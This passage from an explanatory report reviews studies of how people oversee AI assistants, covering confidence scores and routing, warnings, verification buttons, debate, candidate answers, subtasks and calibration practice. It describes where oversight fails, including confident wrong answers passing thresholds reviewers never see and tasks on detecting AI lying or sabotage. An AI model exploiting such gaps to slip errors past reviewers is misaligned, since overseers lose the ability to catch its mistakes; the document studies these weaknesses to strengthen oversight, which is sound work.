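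Overseers also disagree about what a score means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. In the same researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators slightly changed first impressions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right. The experiment measured impressions and did not test whether the indicators would change decisions.

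Before displaying a confidence score, an organisation should check how often the assistant's highest-scoring answers are wrong and whether its wrong answers score lower than its right ones. If they don't, the score will make confident errors harder to catch. If they do, the display should explain the score using past results, such as how many answers with that score were right.

### Routing by confidence

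An organisation can also use a confidence score without showing it to anyone. In confidence-based routing, it accepts the AI's answer when the score is above a threshold and sends the rest to people. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. Their confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the most common verdict, rather than the fact-checker's own report of how sure it was. This score was fairly well calibrated.

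The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences with scores of 62% or less, the raters' vote was more accurate than the AI, at 71.3% versus 60.5%. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the others raised total accuracy to 89.3%. When raters also saw search results and quoted evidence, their vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and total accuracy reached 91.3%.

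The published figures imply that routing also left about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors unchecked, because they were on sentences the AI was confident about. Even perfect raters, seeing only the 280 uncertain sentences, would have raised total accuracy to no more than about 93.5%. Sending the raters more sentences would not have solved this, because the AI was more accurate than they were at higher confidence. With thresholds above about 74%, routing no longer beat the AI alone. An organisation that uses routing should therefore also have people check a random sample of the confident answers to estimate how many errors they contain.

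The gain from 89.3% to 91.3% probably overstates how much the evidence helped. Jain and colleagues let people who had taken part in earlier rounds join the evidence-assisted run, so some of its raters were more experienced than the unaided ones. They also chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

A later wave of experiments used the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Without help, individual raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Routing with their unaided votes gave 90.3% total accuracy, and showing them evidence raised it only to 90.5%, a difference that could be chance. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%. Practice may therefore account for about half of the earlier gain, although the waves are hard to compare exactly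 because they combined different numbers of ratings per sentence.

This later wave is a better guide than the first for an organisation with permanent staff, because a display that helps newcomers may do nothing for experienced overseers or even hold them back. The organisation should keep an unassisted comparison group and repeat the test as its overseers improve.

### Warnings and verification tools

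Warnings are easy to add and are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. Every AI display in Jain and colleagues' trial included several warnings, but raters who saw verdicts with reasoning still relied too much on those verdicts. The trial did not test a display without warnings, so the warnings may have helped a little.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a warning and two other changes to how a language model's advice is shown. In the study, 400 people answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw the model's advice and answered again. Some saw the advice unchanged. Others saw it with a reminder to verify the information, with the words the model was least certain of highlighted, or with the answer left implicit so that they had to work it out. The figures below cover cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's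 first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

All three changes made people resist bad advice more often, but only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad. That result comes from two questions and only just reached significance, without a correction for the number of comparisons. On a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, none of the changes improved the balance. Leaving out the final number made people resist bad advice more often, but they also ignored more good advice. The researchers add that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer.

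If a warning makes overseers reject right and wrong answers alike, it makes them more suspicious without improving their judgment. Highlighting lost 14 points on good advice and gained 18 on bad, so by these figures it helps overall only if at least 44% of the advice that contradicts the overseer is bad. With an accurate assistant, the share may be much lower. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) likewise found that two ways of displaying uncertainty lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, with no sign that the effect was greater when the AI was wrong.

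A verification tool lets the overseer check the assistant's answer. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a question of a health chatbot that gave false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Participants saw a small warning icon, a button they could press to check the answer against evidence, a button they had to press before continuing, or none of these. McVerry (2026) reports in a Penn State University article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, that trust fell only among people who pressed a button, not among those who saw only the icon. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to press the button did so.

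All the information in the experiment was false, so the results cannot show whether checking would also have raised trust in true answers. People who chose to check may also have been more doubtful to begin with. An organisation that offers a verification button should record how often overseers use it, and test it on right answers as well as wrong ones. If half of the overseers never press an optional button, the organisation may have to make the check compulsory, which would add time to every answer.

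## Choosing how answers are checked and who decides

Requiring overseers to check every answer is worth the time only if the checks tend to expose mistakes. Several procedures that seem like they should expose mistakes have failed to do so.

### Independent research

The obvious way to check an answer is to look it up. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be right, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

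Half of the participants also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its answer. The researchers hoped the questions would lead people to facts that exposed an error. Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Neither group beat the deference baseline after about 16 hours of research per participant.

Researching a question made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants started out believing that GPT-4 was probably right, and many became surer of its answer when they found nothing against it. One found nothing that disputed a wrong answer to a medical question and concluded that the AI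 must be correct.

Finding nothing against an answer is good evidence that it is right only if research would usually have exposed a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research never contradicts a right answer. If research exposes 80% of wrong answers, a search that finds no contradiction raises the chance to 94%. If it exposes only 20% of them, the chance rises to 79%. An organisation can estimate how often research exposes wrong answers by having overseers research some answers that it knows to be wrong.

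The guidance may have failed because it was poor. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. Among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was still only 55%. The guidance also made participants gain less confidence in GPT-4's right answers, and it didn't make them warier of its wrong ones. A newer model might write better guidance, and experts might make better use of it.

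### Arguments for both sides

One remedy for confirmation bias is to make people consider the case for the other answer. In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer four two-option questions each while chatting with an older model, GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both options. The model alone scored 75%, people who only chatted with it scored significantly worse at 69%, and those who also read the arguments scored 73%. The arguments may have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but participants would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues reported in the extended version of the paper that the arguments improved accuracy where the model was wrong, but they do not repeat this claim in the 2026 version.

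In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge picks the winner. This should favour the truth if refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

Early results on debate with human judges were encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters argued about QuALITY stories that the judges could not read, and could show them short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, there was no difference between debate and a single adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a gain with AI debaters. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% without help.

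In both studies, however, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the results don't show that debate beats an ordinary assistant that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight procedure had beaten such an assistant with human judges and a leading model. Debate may also have helped partly by revealing passages from stories that the judges could not see, which matters less when overseers can see the evidence themselves.

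In a larger study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues kept the adviser that is wrong half the time but dropped the hidden text. People answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy among people who talked to a single adviser instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had started ten points lower, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, the gap between the final scores could be due to chance.

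Debate did not eliminate overconfidence either. Judges who were at least 85 out of 100 confident after a debate were still wrong a quarter of the time. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy, versus 61.3% for individual judges. Letting the judges discuss the question did not help. With AI models as judges, the effect of debate ranged from a significant gain to a significant loss.

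Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a fairer comparison, though only with AI judges. One model proposed its own answer to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic helped a weaker judge, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic recognised wrong answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If the same holds for people, an organisation could get most of the benefit from a single independent critique, provided its overseers check the critique's claims.

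### Candidate answers and subtasks

An assistant can list several possible answers instead of arguing for one. Seeing a rival answer might remind the overseer that the assistant's top answer could be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

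The improvement came mostly from people adopting right answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The list helped most when it saved them work, for example by giving them a specific claim to look for in a long text.

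Another approach is to divide a question into subtasks so that people can focus on the parts the model is unsure of. In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and gave each an answer and a confidence score. People answered the subtasks that scored below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined all the answers into a final one.

This raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY and 10 points on questions that people could research online, but lowered it by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because there were few questions of each kind. The subtasks made no difference on three tests of spotting deception. The model had often divided up the wrong problem. For example, when given a conversation about gardening, it created subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the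 conversation was behaving suspiciously. An organisation that uses subtasks should therefore check that they cover what its overseers are supposed to judge.

Shi and colleagues tested both methods with 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI was lying and whether its planned actions were safe. To discourage raters from picking the model's top answer, the researchers showed up to three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence. The table compares the majority answers of raters with and without help.

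| Form of help | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 36.7% without help, 20.6% with | +7.3 points | 62.5% without help, 61.7% with |
| Subtasks | 36.2% without help, 21.8% with | +11.5 points | 62.5% without help, 64.5% with |

Subtasks modestly improved overall accuracy, but raters who used them corrected far fewer of the model's errors, which measuring only overall accuracy would miss. Raters with either kind of help also did worse on a task close to real oversight, recognising detailed unsafe plans. Raters without help recognised 89.7% of these plans, compared with 81.2% for raters who saw candidate answers and 84.9% for those who worked through subtasks.

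Hiding the model's ranking did not stop people from choosing the answer it ranked first. On the lie-detection questions, when that answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a listed answer chose the right one. The assistant also often left people few subtasks to do. On a quiz about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

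Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not prove that the help caused the drop. They also sorted questions by whether the model was right when it answered alone, but the advice a rater saw may have differed from that answer. On two of the datasets, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting, so some of the advice was worse than the answers it gave alone. Even so, the pattern matches the one Jain and colleagues found with verdicts and explanations.

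### A case in which reviewers caught most mistakes

Breaking up a decision worked better when legal specialists chose the parts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues studied debt cases in Los Angeles that the court decides without hearing from the debtor. Court staff have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. Working with the court, the researchers built an assistant that checks seven broader requirements, each made up of narrow questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. For each question, the assistant gives a verdict, an explanation and quotations from the case file, and software matches the quotations to the original documents.

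Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training, including practice on acceptable and unacceptable cases, and then reviewed 12 cases each. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and, averaged across the requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though these differences could be due to chance.

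Some overreliance remained. For most requirements, assisted students accepted a wrong recommendation in a few cases where unassisted students had judged the requirement correctly. Serious defects were rare, so the study provides little evidence about how well students caught each kind. Assisted students found 94% of the 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, compared with 61% for unassisted students. They found 63% of the 19 cases with address problems, compared with 68% for unassisted students.

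This assistant showed verdicts and explanations, which did harm in other trials. The task may explain the difference, because a quotation from the file can settle whether a complaint gives a date, and checking the quotation is quicker than searching 55 pages for it. Training may have helped too, but all the students received it, so the study cannot show how much. It also does not show whether experienced court staff with less time would do as well.

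### Deciding between the human and the AI

People and AI systems often make different mistakes, so an organisation could gain a lot by choosing whichever is right on each question. In Shi and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of questions. On another 12.7%, it was wrong and the unassisted raters were right. Always choosing correctly between them would therefore have given 78.0% accuracy.

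In practice, none of this gain appeared on average across the 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment, model and human help that Shi and colleagues tried. Even with the best-performing selection rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall. Xu and colleagues found a gain of 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%, but their study was too small to distinguish that from zero. Jain and colleagues found a larger gain, but on a single fact-checking task.

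Selection failed largely because confidence only weakly indicated which answers were right. A standard measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Shi and colleagues measured 0.73 for Claude Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. On Xu and colleagues' deception tests, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than guessing. Rescaling the scores to match past accuracy can improve calibration, but it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

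Sending reviewers only the answers the AI is unsure about also lets confident errors through unchecked, as in Jain and colleagues' trial. Training that makes an assistant sound surer could make this worse. If its stated confidence rises on wrong answers as well as right ones, more errors will pass the confidence threshold. Reviewers will not notice, because they never see the answers above it.

Using the answer from whichever of the AI or the human is more confident avoids a fixed threshold, but anything that raises the human's confidence can change which answer is chosen. In Shi and colleagues' trial, raters who had worked through subtasks were more confident, so their answers were chosen more often. The combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate than with unassisted raters, a difference that could be due to chance.

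Routing questions by type may be more promising. Xu and colleagues found that people were good at recognising manipulation and everyday signs of fraud, while the AI was better at recognising technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. When Shi and colleagues had a language model choose between the human and the AI based on the question's content, it used more of the humans' corrections than one of the confidence-based rules did, but it also overruled more of the AI's right answers. Under any rule, it would make sense for an organisation to record the overseer's judgment before showing any AI help, so that corrections the overseer would have made alone are not lost.

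### Practice with known answers

Overseers might judge an assistant better if they first practised on questions with known answers. They would judge an answer, state their confidence, learn whether they were right and adjust. Bowman and colleagues proposed this kind of practice for later experiments. Participants would practise on a different task from the one being tested, so that they could learn which methods worked without seeing answers during the test. Bowman and colleagues also expected that explicit calibration training would have brought their participants' confidence closer to their accuracy.

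Practice works best if the scoring rewards honest confidence. Michael and colleagues' judges gave a probability for each answer and received a score of

log₂(*p*)

where *p* is the probability they had given to the right answer. They also lost 0.05 points for each extra round of debate. Leaving that charge aside, a judge who is 90% confident loses 0.15 points when right and 3.3 points when wrong. Now take a judge who is right only 60% of the time. Claiming 90% confidence would cost this judge an average of 1.42 points per question, while admitting to 60% would cost 0.97. Exaggeration therefore lowers the average score, and so does false modesty. The judges saw the right answer after every debate and were fairly well calibrated overall, but they remained overconfident when they felt most sure.

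Li and Steyvers provide good evidence that people can learn from feedback when an assistant's confidence score is informative. It is less clear whether the lesson carries over to a new task or lasts once the feedback stops. Feedback also does not guarantee better answers, since Bowman and colleagues' participants barely improved over 100 questions.

When overseers practice on ordinary questions, a good assistant makes too few errors for them to learn from, but adding more errors may teach them to expect too many. Trainers can reduce this problem by telling overseers how often the assistant is wrong in normal work. To check whether the training lasts, trainers could slip known errors into routine work without saying which cases contain them. Invented errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's own, so it is better to reuse mistakes the assistant has made.

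In real oversight, the correct answers are often unknown. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear. An organisation can pay experts to settle a sample of questions, but only those the experts can answer. If the assistant is more reliable on those questions than on harder ones, practising on them will teach overseers to trust it too much on the questions that nobody can check.
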